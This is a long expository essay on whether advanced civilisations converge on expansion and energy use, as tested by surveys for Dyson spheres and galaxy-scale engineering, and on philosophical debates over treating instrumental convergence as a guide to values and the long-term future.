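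By then the project had three more candidates (H, I and J). In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked every candidate except G by measuring whether the infrared glow was centred on the star and by searching deeper images for faint neighbours. They found significant contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence of it in A, marginal evidence in E, F, H and J, and no obvious sign in D or I.

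*Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope found a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each of two of the stars, D and E. At 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2 per cent of the combined light and star E about 10 per cent; the galaxies supply the rest. A Dyson sphere would be far too small for Webb to separate from its star, so these separate sources cannot be Dyson spheres around D and E. Star D had passed the earlier check despite the nearby galaxy, so the fact that star I also passed is only weak evidence that nothing lies behind it.

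Zackrisson and colleagues explain why the original team underestimated the number of such coincidences. The chance that a suitably bright galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 12 in a million. Suazo and colleagues applied this to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But a star could be on that list because a galaxy behind it had supplied the infrared light. Applied to all five million stars, the same chance gives about 60 cases. That is too high, because later stages of the search would have removed many of them, but enough could easily remain to account for all seven candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues think that faint, dusty galaxies could explain every candidate, although nobody has counted galaxies that faint.

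An earlier stage of the project covered more than 100 million stars and showed that at most about 1 star in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere of the kinds easiest to detect. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so this limit would still allow a million such spheres.

### What an empty survey can rule out

Suppose someone assigns equal probability to three possibilities: no other civilisation is within range, others are there but do not expand, or others are there and openly use whole galaxies. A sensitive survey then finds nothing. Either of the first two possibilities would lead to this result, so each now has a probability of about one half, while the third has almost none. The odds between the first two have not changed, and further empty surveys of the same kind will not change them.

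What a survey limits is a product:

(share of galaxies with a civilisation old enough to have spread) × (chance that it spreads and burns energy openly)

If this product is below 1 in 6,500, a small value of either factor could explain it. If civilisations are rare, instrumental convergence could still be as strong as anyone has claimed.

The more civilisations there are, however, the harder it is to explain the silence by restraint, because the explanation has to cover every one of them. In a discussion of Sandberg and colleagues' aestivation hypothesis, a reader pointed out that a single exception would make large-scale engineering visible. If each of Huang's 19,617 galaxies had contained a thousand independent civilisations, fewer than about 1 in 6.5 million of those civilisations could have taken over its galaxy.

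### Loud civilisations that are far away

The grabby aliens model still assumes that some civilisations expand, and attributes the lack of detections to their distance from us. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) divide civilisations into "loud" ones, which expand, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there, and "quiet" ones, which are much harder to see.

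They started from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared strangely early. Suppose life must pass through n very unlikely steps to reach our level. The chance of completing them all by time t then grows as tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after today. Loud civilisations would explain our early arrival, because once they have filled the universe nobody new can appear, so anyone who arises independently must do so early.

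The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from a different fact:

- The number of hard steps comes from the history of life on Earth.
- The rate at which loud civilisations appear comes from assuming that humanity's date is typical of theirs.
- Their speed of expansion comes from our not seeing any of them in the sky.

The last estimate depends on a selection effect: astronomers like ours can exist only where no loud civilisation has arrived. If settlers travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, they have already occupied v³ of the volume from which anyone could see them. This leaves 88 per cent of that volume unoccupied if they travel at half the speed of light, but only 3 per cent at 0.99 of light speed, so very few astronomers would see such fast settlers before they arrived. Our not seeing any loud civilisations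 therefore suggests that they spread fast.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one between 200 million and 2 billion years from now.

On these figures, the surveys of nearby galaxies hardly test the model. A sample of 100,000 galaxies would contain the birthplace of at most one loud civilisation, and at the low end of the range the chance that it contains one is about 1 in 300. The 3/N rule also requires the galaxies to be independent of one another, and they are not. A fast-expanding civilisation that had taken many of them would probably have taken ours too, and nobody would be here to do the survey.

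The model's agreement with the facts is also weak support for it, because a model with three adjustable parameters can usually fit three facts. The timing puzzle disappears if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years, so evidence for both would remove the main reason to believe in loud civilisations. A nearby region of altered galaxies with a slowly advancing edge would contradict the estimate of how fast loud civilisations expand.

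Finding the ruins of another civilisation in the Milky Way would count against convergence. Assuming that loud (expanding) civilisations begin as quiet ones, Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 become loud. Within this model, the ruins would therefore suggest that most civilisations stay quiet.

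### Civilisations that do not grow

Other writers drop the assumption that advanced civilisations keep growing. In 2009, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed a "sustainability solution", arguing that fast growth might be as unsustainable across a galaxy as it is on a planet. Civilisations that tried it would have collapsed, leaving only those that grew slowly or not at all. On this view, the lack of detections rules out fast-growing civilisations but not modest ones, even in the Milky Way.

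Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, suggest a mechanism. When a city's population doubles, its output and energy use more than double. Growth of this kind can outrun even exponential growth. For example, if the yearly increase in energy use is proportional to its present level raised to the power 1.15, and growth starts at 2 per cent a year, demand becomes infinite after

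1/(0.15 × 0.02) ≈ 330 years

That is impossible, and although an innovation can postpone the crisis, each postponement is shorter than the last. Wong and Bartlett expect a planetary civilisation either to burn out or to notice the danger and choose stability over growth, which they call a homeostatic awakening. Live Science's *Why have aliens never visited Earth?* quotes them as saying that either outcome "would be consistent with the observed absence" of galaxy-wide civilisations. Failing to find such civilisations therefore does not test the mechanism.

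The magazine Reason dismissed the analysis as a "gussied-up Malthusian parable", after Thomas Malthus, who feared that population would outgrow the food supply. A more specific difficulty is that the faster-than-proportional growth of cities comes from people meeting and exchanging ideas. Colonies light-years apart could not interact closely enough to grow as one city does, and the collapse of one need not bring down the rest. For the analysis to hold, burnout would have to strike every civilisation before it founded its first independent colony.

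In his transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, the futurist John Smart proposes that advanced civilisations converge on shrinking rather than expanding. Intelligence everywhere moves towards smaller, denser and more efficient machines, and finally to something like a black hole, so advanced civilisations would have little use for distant stars. But a civilisation with an insatiable goal could build its dense computers around every star it reached, and Smart needs to explain why none does.

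Selection might favour civilisations that stay quiet. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, considers the possibility that species which advertise themselves tend to be wiped out, and that others keep quiet because they fear this. Waste heat is hard to hide, so a civilisation would then risk much more by burning energy than by owning it. This explanation also requires attackers who can destroy a civilisation that holds many stars without becoming conspicuous themselves.

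*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) suggests that using a star's whole energy output may be physically impossible. If so, there are probably no Dyson spheres to find, however many civilisations exist.

Finally, settlers might spread widely while using little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that the surveys make loud, galaxy-wide civilisations look rare or absent, but argues that those surveys provide little evidence about quiet machines. It recommends looking for artefacts nearby, for example in detailed images of the Moon.

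| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No one else is there | No sign of technology anywhere | Any confirmed sign |
| Fast growth is unsustainable | Small, slow-growing civilisations, or the ruins of fast-growing ones | A galaxy-wide energy user that had lasted for hundreds of millions of years |
| Burnout or a deliberate end to growth | At most, brief bursts of high energy use | A civilisation that kept growing long after settling other stars |
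| Advanced life turns inward | Brief signals or small projects from young civilisations, then silence | An old civilisation spread widely through ordinary space |
| Conspicuous species are destroyed | Old civilisations that hide or use little energy | An old civilisation that makes no attempt to hide |
| Expansion is quiet | Probes or debris, perhaps in our own solar system | Thorough searches of the Moon and asteroids that find nothing |

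A long-lived galaxy full of Dyson spheres would count against most of these explanations. If surveys keep finding nothing, astronomers will need instruments that can detect much smaller civilisations to tell the first row from the others. Curtis and colleagues imagined an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on the region around the Sun. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to notice. The astronomer could confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within roughly 16 to 33 light-years.

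## Philosophical arguments: should shared means be treated as ends?

If astronomers found a thousand galaxies full of Dyson spheres, people would still have to decide whether building one was worthwhile. A few writers think convergence settles this question. They argue that if agents with almost any aim would seek the same things, everyone ought to value those things. Others have reached a similar conclusion from physics, or from the likely wishes of civilisations far more advanced than ours.

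### Mijic's and Hollerith's proposals

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Mijic proposed an objective basis for ethics. He had reached Omohundro's conclusion independently and applied it to a whole civilisation with its own idea of the good life. Here U stands for what the civilisation values for its own sake, and I(U) for the means that U makes worth having.

Mijic's examples of U were deliberately odd. One civilisation wants to maximise the number of red-haired people, and another the number of prayers to Zeus. Both need large populations, so both want progress in physics, engineering and economics, which takes knowledge and creativity. Nobody can predict who will have the next great idea, and people who all think alike have fewer of them, so Mijic added diversity and some kinds of freedom to the list of instrumental values, I(U). He thought that even a civilisation devoted to paperclips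 would want everything on it. I(U) barely changes even when U varies enormously, and he proposed that we adopt its contents as our final values.

The last items on his list depend on more assumptions than the first. A paperclip civilisation needs inventions, but it needs free people only as long as they are its best source of inventions. If machines could invent with fewer resources, it would still need energy but would no longer need people to be free.

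Hollerith's goal system zero turns two of the shared means, security and a better model of reality, into ends. He expected the pursuit of security to involve building the capacity for vast computations and sending machines out from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. Most agents would do these things as a means to something else, such as planting a garden. An agent that followed goal system zero would keep doing them forever, without moving on to any further goal.

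One reader liked this idea because ordinary human goals seemed to him no better founded. He argued that if happiness were our goal, everybody should want to become a "wirehead", a person whose brain is kept in permanent bliss, and most people don't want that. But people who refuse usually do so because they also care about other things, such as their friends or the truth. Their refusal shows that human values are complicated, but gives them no reason to replace those values with security and physics.

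### When the chocolate runs out

Yudkowsky replied to Mijic in a blog essay, *Invisible Frameworks*. A repost for discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, dates the original to 22 August 2008.

One of his objections is that an instrumental reason disappears along with the end it serves. Driving helps people buy chocolate, get to dinner parties and even buy and make more cars. Nearly every intelligent agent has some use for travel, so by Mijic's test travel should be a final value. Somebody who valued travel this way would drive around with no destination. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that people usually don't drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone, but they often become confused when they talk about "goals" in the abstract.

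Yudkowsky also accused Mijic of counting the same value twice. Suppose the chocolate is worth 10 to a shopper and there is a 90 per cent chance that the shop has some. The trip is then worth 9, and the shopper should stay at home if it costs more than that. A shopper who also values the trip at 9 for its own sake will think it worth 18, and will go even if it costs 15.

Yudkowsky suspected that Mijic had listed creativity but not driving because creativity already appealed to him. Another reader suggested that destroying every agent with different aims should also count as a universal instrumental value, since it would be useful to most agents. Tyler replied that animals rarely wage war on the rest of their own species because they would lose more than they gained. That may explain animal behaviour well, but it doesn't defend the moral proposal, because killing rivals would pass Mijic's test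 if the gains ever outweighed the losses.

Some shared means are also things that people value for their own sake. Mijic quoted the philosopher William Frankena's list of goods, which Yudkowsky preferred to Mijic's own list. It includes health, strength, knowledge and understanding. Somebody might enjoy knowing how many moons a distant planet has even if nobody will ever use the information. That person values knowledge as an end, but not because agents with other goals, such as making paperclips, also want it.

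A commenter in another discussion offered a better defence of turning means into ends, which is that natural selection has already done it. Our ancestors' appetites for food, sex and status helped them leave descendants, and we now want these things for themselves. People who use contraception still want sex. So a means can become an end, and many ends that began this way are fine. But the same process probably also gave us our taste for revenge, so knowing where an end came from isn't enough to decide whether to keep it.

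### Who decides that agreement matters?

No action appeals to every possible mind, although Mijic called his values universal. Yudkowsky imagined a green button and pointed out that, whatever it does, we can describe a mind that wants only to leave it alone. Mijic can therefore only make claims about what *most* minds would do. Because there are infinitely many possible minds, the share that would press the button depends on how much weight we give to each kind. The answer also depends on how we classify actions, because most minds may choose to "travel" even if most would not choose to "drive a car".

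If we fix the weights and the categories, "How many agents do this?" has a single correct answer, which was the objectivity that Mijic wanted. But so does "How much health is there in this region?" if we define health precisely.

Yudkowsky made the point with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only that every heap contains a prime number of pebbles. If someone tells them that 91 is 7 times 13, they will break up a heap of 91. Humans can agree with the arithmetic but have no reason to touch the heap. A paperclip maximiser could likewise agree that most agents find travel useful and still want only paperclips. The fact that most agents want something motivates only those who already care what most agents want. Choosing convergence as the test of value is therefore a value judgement, just as choosing health would be. Yudkowsky thought this test appealed to Mijic because humans evolved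 to expect a valid argument to persuade anybody.

One reader tried to repair the proposal by calling an action moral if most agents *who accept this definition* consider it moral. Those agents would at least have to agree with one another. But if most of them approved of torture, torture would be moral by their definition, and they would have no reason to change their minds.

Mijic first replied that Yudkowsky had set an impossible standard. If a theory is objectively right only when every possible computer program accepts it, a program that always prints "I disagree" refutes every theory. He thought other criteria, rooted in reality, might still single out certain values, which he proposed to call "objectively canonical". The complaint is fair, but Yudkowsky didn't apply that standard to his own values, since he held that health and happiness matter even though a Pebblesorter would never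 see why.

After long thought, Mijic accepted that the criticism was largely correct. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which one can reject. He asked "quite frankly, who cares?" about saving the idea of canonical values, though he thought it could probably be done.

Even before this, Mijic had not wanted to build his proposal into an AI. He said it would be far too dangerous to base the goals of a "seed AI", an AI designed to improve itself, on any new philosophical idea. He thought developers should give it the values that people already have, and suggested Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a plan for an AI to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Mijic himself wanted to make the philosophy of transhumanism more precise. Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and he came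 to see his proposal as a clear statement of a common theme in their writing, which he called "techno-worship".

Agreement about means can also make people's values look more alike than they are. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how good a future to expect, notes that people with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy. These goods serve many different goals, so the agreement is weak evidence that people share ends. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both vote for a new hospital, but they may disagree sharply about what to do with a galaxy.

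### Two switches

Shulman was the commenter whose example of pleasure and suffering led Mijic to qualify his claim. He added that each agent might prefer all agents together to have *less* power, if that served its own ends better. Mijic had meant each agent on its own, and a puzzle from the discussion of *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks* shows how much depends on that qualification. Two switches control the amount of happiness in the world:

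| | Second switch left alone | Second switch flipped |
|---|---|---|
| First switch left alone | +1 | −1 |
| First switch flipped | +3 | −3 |

Flipping the first switch triples the size of the outcome, good or bad, as a large gift of energy might. An agent that controls both switches will flip only the first if it wants happiness, for a result of +3, and both if it wants misery, for −3. Both agents flip the first switch despite their opposite aims, so Mijic's test would count flipping it as something worth valuing.

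Now suppose that each agent controls only the first switch and its opponent controls the second. The agent that wants happiness will leave the first switch alone, because flipping it would turn a result of −1 into −3. The agent that wants misery will also leave it alone, because flipping it would turn +1 into +3. They still make the same choice, but now they both refuse the extra power.

Between these cases, the choice depends on the probability q that whoever controls the second switch shares the aims of the agent at the first. For the first agent's aims, flipping the first switch is worth 6q − 3 on average and leaving it alone is worth 2q − 1, so flipping is better only if q is more than 1/2. A civilisation that thought its descendants would probably work against its aims would therefore have a reason to leave them less energy.

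Agents with opposed aims can divide a territory or agree on limits instead of fighting, and both may gain from the deal. But we need to know each agent's final values to know which deals it would accept, and Mijic had hoped to avoid relying on final values.

### Siding with the universe

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from thermodynamics. Eric Schneider, who with James Kay had argued that mature forests degrade more sunlight, later wrote *Into the Cool* (2005) with the science writer Dorion Sagan. They summed up the second law as "nature abhors a gradient", where a gradient is a difference in temperature, pressure or concentration. They argued that life has the natural purpose of reducing gradients.

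One of Tyler's critics complained that Schneider and Sagan were using the word "purpose" in two senses. The purpose of a heart is to pump blood, but people who ask about the purpose of life usually want to know what to live for. *less wrong 2008 articles summaries*, a digest of posts mostly by Yudkowsky, describes the related mistake of treating purpose as an inherent property of a thing, when it belongs to the agent or process that produced the thing. A knife is for cutting because somebody made it to cut. Even a real designer's purpose need not bind the thing designed. Parents might have a child to help on the farm, but the child is free to become a dentist.

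Effective accelerationism (e/acc) bases a political programme on this physics. The movement began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In its founding notes, the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" by working with a "thermodynamic bias" towards larger and smarter civilisations, which find more free energy and convert it into utility.

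Whether physics has such a bias is doubtful, but suppose it does. The argument then has two premises:

- The universe tends to produce civilisations that use more and more free energy.
- We ought to promote whatever the universe tends to produce.

The philosopher David Hume warned in 1740 that writers often move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Here the second premise supplies the step, but few people would accept it in other cases. Human bodies tend to age and die, and nobody blames doctors for resisting this. A participant in the discussion with Tyler joked about founding a religion whose commandments would include being made of matter and being attracted by gravity. A hermit obeys the second law as fully as an emperor does, so the law gives us no reason to imitate one rather than the other.

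It also isn't obvious which tendency we would have to follow. Tyler's critic pointed out that living things use energy to build ordered cells, which lowers the entropy inside their own bodies. By the same reasoning, someone could conclude that we ought to create order. He also asked whether Tyler would torture some children if aliens promised to blow up a star in return. A large exploding star releases more energy than 10³⁴ people get from their food in a lifetime, so anyone who refuses the offer can give dissipation only very little moral weight.

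The founders of e/acc don't seem to value dissipation for its own sake either, since they want free energy turned into *utility*. A hospital and an electric heater that each draw a kilowatt produce entropy at about the same rate, and thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer the hospital. Somebody who cared most about entropy would want to push stars into black holes. The better case for e/acc is that larger and smarter civilisations would contain more of what makes life good. This is an ordinary moral claim, and people can argue for it by pointing to longer lives or less poverty, without appealing to physics.

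It is also unclear what siding with a tendency could achieve. If the growth of energy use is inevitable, it will happen without anyone's support, and if people can slow it down, they still have to decide whether they should. The 2008 digest includes a thought experiment in which morality is written on a great stone tablet and its commands turn out to be horrible. We would probably wish that the tablet said something else, which raises the question of why we shouldn't ignore it and do what we wish it said. We could treat a horrible law of nature the same way, as far as it left us any choice.

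### Values that lose

Competition provides a more serious reason to adopt the shared means. Even admirable values will have little influence on the far future if the people who hold them lose their territory to others. Followers of the philosopher Nick Land, whose writing helped to inspire accelerationism, go further and argue that under open-ended selection, the only goals that last are self-preservation, gathering resources and, above all, the growth of intelligence. Instrumental values would then become final ones, and the distinction between means and ends would eventually disappear.

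A more moderate argument is that gathering resources may change what a civilisation wants. People who start a business to pay for an early retirement sometimes find that they would rather keep running it. Instrumental convergence seems to suggest that a civilisation would spend billions of years collecting galaxies and then turn them into whatever it had wanted all along. But after a billion years of doing nothing but expanding, it might have forgotten its original aims or lost interest in them.

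As predictions, these arguments depend on how much aims other than growth would disadvantage a civilisation in competition. Shulman's patient settlers send out the same probes as everyone else and carry their plans for happy lives with them, so competition would hardly affect them. Land's followers need to show a case where caring about anything besides growth is a serious disadvantage.

Suppose there is such a case. The threat still gives a civilisation only an instrumental reason to compete. For example, let its chance of surviving equal s, the share of its resources that it spends on competing. What it can expect to achieve of its own aims is then

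s × (1 − s)

| Share spent on competing | Chance of surviving | Expected achievement of its aims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

A civilisation that puts everything into competing is sure to survive but achieves nothing it originally wanted. The best choice here is to spend half its resources on competing. Stiffer competition would raise the best share, but a civilisation that kept its original aims would never have a reason to spend everything this way.

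If competition left no room for a civilisation's aims, continuing to fight for them might be pointless, but that wouldn't make the winners' aims any better. A gardener who knows that bindweed will eventually cover the garden has no reason to start preferring bindweed, and the flowers are still worth having in the meantime. Farming displaced most hunter-gatherers, but that didn't make the lives they had already lived less worthwhile.

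The argument from competition gives people a reason to care about power and the rules under which they compete. Someone who values art and friendship should worry about competition that would eliminate both, and may want to prevent it.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom proposes a different way the preferences of advanced civilisations might matter to us. His 2024 paper uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. The host might be one civilisation or many, and its members might cooperate or work against one another. He gives three reasons to think it exists. A very large or infinite universe probably contains other civilisations with superintelligent machines. We may be living in a simulation, in which case whoever runs it would belong to the host. And many religions hold that powerful supernatural beings exist.

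Whereas Mijic counted what all possible agents would do, including imaginary ones, Bostrom considers agents that may really exist and may care how we behave. These agents might want others to follow certain norms even in regions they don't control. We could then have a prudential reason to comply, because powerful agents can reward or punish us. We would also have a moral reason if, as some views of ethics hold, morality is partly a system by which agents coordinate their plans. Bostrom recommends humility towards these agents' norms, including in the design of superintelligent AI, which might be better than we are at discovering them.

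A critic writing in 2026 argued that this reasoning climbs a ladder on which each step needs the ones below it. Spelled out, the steps are roughly these:

- Other advanced civilisations exist.
- They are rational in a sense that lets us reason about them.
- Some of them can coordinate over enormous distances.
- They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
- Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
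- A superintelligent AI could discover what the preferences are.

If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them are true is 26 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is less than 2 per cent. Bostrom doesn't need certainty, because even a small chance of offending a very powerful host might be worth avoiding. But we can try to avoid offending it only if we have some idea what would offend it. If the host is as likely to want us to settle other stars as to want us to stay at home, and would care equally strongly in either case, its possible existence gives us no reason to do one rather than the other.

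Coordination is a particularly difficult step. The critic distinguishes norms, which persist because several parties expect one another to follow them, from domination, where a stronger party imposes a rule while losing almost nothing itself. Domination could give us a prudential reason to obey, but hardly a moral one. Civilisations that meet at a border might develop norms through trade or conflict, but messages could take thousands of years, and neither side could easily check what the other was doing deep inside its own territory.

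Civilisations that never meet would have to coordinate by reasoning about one another. An agent that expects distant agents to think similarly may treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that they will cooperate too. This evidence weakens as their ways of thinking differ more, and we know very little about how aliens think. The critic suspects that even the concepts people use to imagine alien minds are too human for the task.

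Many advanced civilisations might also take no part in the host, some because they care only about their own region and others because they are hiding for fear of attack. A civilisation that slept until the universe was colder, as Sandberg and his co-authors imagined, could wake and reject norms that the others had agreed on in the meantime. If the host were a small minority of advanced civilisations, its preferences would have a weaker moral claim on us, though we might still have good reason to fear it.

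Instrumental convergence does little to strengthen the ladder. Two civilisations that both want the same galaxy agree that galaxies are useful, but they can still disagree about who should have it. A norm would have to settle such conflicts and make sense to beings with very different bodies and societies. The critic offers a few guesses at such norms, such as not contaminating moons that already have life and not creating AI systems that suffer, but people already have reasons to follow both even if they have never heard of the cosmic host.

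## What convergence would mean for the value of the long-term future

Even if the shared means don't deserve to be ends, their spread would affect how good the far future is. A rough formula separates the parts:

value of the future = resources gathered × share left after competition × good done with each unit

If instrumental convergence holds, almost any capable civilisation will gather a great deal of resources, so urging it to gather more would do little to improve the future. Competition reduces the share of those resources left to use. How much good each remaining unit does depends on the final values of whoever ends up with it, and some values could lead to more harm than good.

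### What competition trades away

A company racing to build advanced AI has a reason to skip safety tests that would slow it down. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) generalised this in *AI Governance*, writing that people will feel pressure to give up something they value if it makes them less competitive in an important contest. He calls this value erosion, and his present-day examples include privacy and relative equality. In a handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) adds that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a hearing in Congress included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

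Dafoe cites models in which two rivals together spend half the value of a prize on competing for it. In the simplest version, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and n equally matched rivals together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value. Ten rivals would waste 90 per cent of it, and a hundred would waste 99 per cent. Dafoe expects real contests between states to be worse than such models predict, because leaders misjudge risks and tend to think their own side is behaving more safely than the other. A race to settle space might waste less, because Sandberg estimates that fast settlement usually needs only a tiny share of the resources it reaches.

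A common objection to the idea of value erosion is that technology and competition have made people richer and freer over the long run. Dafoe answers that life did not obviously improve after the spread of farming. It did improve after the Industrial Revolution, but perhaps because machines made human labour more productive and strong states needed educated, free citizens. On this account, freedom spread partly because it was useful. AI could end the improvement in people's lives if it mostly replaced workers instead of helping them, and if governments no longer needed their citizens' support.

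If a race wastes half the resources but leaves the winners' aims intact, they can still spend the other half on gardens or theorems. Convergence on gathering resources is then only a first stage, as it is for Shulman's patient settlers. The loss is much greater if the race also changes what the winners want, though the two futures might look the same while the race lasts. Once every star has an owner, the owners go on building probes and defences because nobody wants anything else.

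A future of the second kind could still have some value. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that some things most agents need, such as knowledge or great feats of engineering, may also be good in themselves. But people usually produce less of something when they want it only as a means than when they want it for its own sake. Someone who reads to be well informed, for example, will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that such by-products probably wouldn't provide most of the value a future could have.

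### Does it matter who settles space?

Many people who care about the far future put preventing human extinction first. How much survival adds to the far future depends partly on what would happen without us. Suppose human settlement of our region of space is worth 1. If others would settle it in our absence with probability q, and their settlement would be worth r, human survival adds

1 − q × r

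The table gives the result when q is 0.8.

| Settlement by others | r | What human survival adds |
|---|---|---|
| As good as ours | 1 | 0.2 |
| A tenth as good | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Worth nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, by half as much as ours is good | −0.5 | 1.4 |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that r is probably low. If humans died out, another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might arrive, but their values would probably overlap less with ours than our descendants' would. Buhler (2023) replies in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* that this may be true of civilisations that expand little, but that among the most expansionist ones, selection favours whatever helps expansion. Human and alien settlers would then end up with similar values, and r would be close to 1.

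Buhler's reply works only if civilisations converge on ends as well as means. If only the means converge, other civilisations are more likely to expand, which raises q, but r could still take any value. Buhler also accepts that aliens might be less likely than humans to value things like pleasure, and that earlier settlement may be better if it does good. Waiting a billion years for aliens would waste about a tenth of the light a star like the Sun emits in its lifetime. His argument applies better if an asteroid destroys humanity than if an AI does, because the AI might take the region and keep others out.

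Buhler thinks concern about suffering is especially likely to disappear. He imagines two groups that both want to fill space with pleasure, but only one minds causing suffering. If careless settlement causes some suffering for every unit of pleasure, only the group that minds has a reason to slow down.

Patient settlers can put off creating happy lives until the race is over, but Buhler argues that they can't put off preventing suffering. They have to prepare for conflict before they meet a rival and check in advance whether the programs that run their probes can suffer. They must also protect their goals from error, because a slightly garbled plan for happy minds is more likely to produce miserable ones than a garbled plan for buildings is to produce trees.

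How much a group loses through this caution depends on where its rivals start. Suppose caution delays the group's departure by 100 years. If its rival starts from a distant galaxy and both travel at nearly the speed of light, the border where they meet moves by only 50 light-years. If both start from the Earth, the cautious group arrives 100 years late at every star and may get nothing. Buhler's argument is therefore much stronger for factions within one civilisation than for civilisations that arose far apart, unless caution also slows every later step.

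*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* gives a reason for more hope. People are mostly lazy rather than cruel, so they cause suffering when it saves them effort, and the most efficient technologies don't seem to involve suffering. A tractor does an ox's work without suffering. But efficiency can also increase suffering for a long time. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year. Nobody knows whether the most efficient mind able to run a probe can feel pain, and much depends on this for space settlement.

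If later generations won't care about suffering, people who care now have a special reason to act. Buhler recommends that they work on safeguards that would hinder later settlers very little. The hindrance must be small, because selection that removed concern for suffering would also remove any safeguard that slowed settlers down.

In a later post, *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) questions whether anyone can tell if human survival makes the far future better. An estimate has to combine guesses about aliens, digital minds, wild animals and future wars, and the evidence doesn't settle how to weigh them. Buhler asks where our intuitions about such things come from. Evolution selected against people who couldn't reason about predators, but it couldn't select against mistaken beliefs about the next billion years. It may even have favoured a belief that having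 descendants is good, whether or not that is true.

One reply to Buhler's doubt is that people can prove theorems about infinity, which evolution didn't train them to do either. But nobody can check a forecast about the next billion years the way mathematicians can check a proof. The doubt applies equally to confident pessimism, and even if it is justified, the ordinary reason to prevent extinction remains, which is that it would kill everyone alive.

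### Could reflection bring agreement?

Competition might matter less if people came to agree on what is good before they settled space. This would be a convergence of final values, and for a different reason from selection: people would change their minds because they had thought harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this hope on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. They distinguish two degrees of agreement:

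- "WAM-convergence" is widespread, accurate and motivational. Most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and this understanding strongly influences what they do.
- "Partial AM-convergence" requires this only of a minority, which might hold as little as a millionth of all power.

In both cases, people must want to do what is best *whatever that turns out to be*. Someone who would keep helping the poor even after learning that something else was better doesn't meet this condition.

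People who agree today may drift apart as they reflect further, because they have done so little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that past moral progress will continue. Their reasons are that modern people would be expected to approve of the process that gave them their values, and that those values may have spread because they suited industrial economies.

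Their main argument is that people may not converge on the same values whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are such truths, they may well seem alien to most people, who might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of having to change. If there are none, nothing ensures that people who start from different places and reflect in different ways will reach the same answer. Even two people who both want only to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If they had to settle ten such questions and had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten only 11 per cent of the time.

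Great wealth might make people more generous, since they can satisfy most of their own needs and still have plenty left. Billionaires don't provide much support for this, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return. Wealth left over after people meet their other needs goes to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, and these can be selfish, such as a wish for ever more copies of oneself. So a civilisation could end up spending most of its resources on a goal that isn't good.

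MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose one group wants a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and doesn't care about other galaxies, while another wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes everything else, both get nearly all they want.

Trade achieves much less if both groups always want more galaxies, but for different purposes. With equal power, each gets about half of what it wants, and swapping galaxies won't help. They could do better by sharing galaxies if one use served both aims. For example, a society of people who were both blissful and wise might give one group 90 per cent of the bliss it wanted and the other 90 per cent of the wisdom. But if the two goals are precise and different, the best uses of a galaxy for each will probably not overlap much. Insatiable goals are the best reason to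 expect a civilisation to keep expanding, but they also leave the least room for trade.

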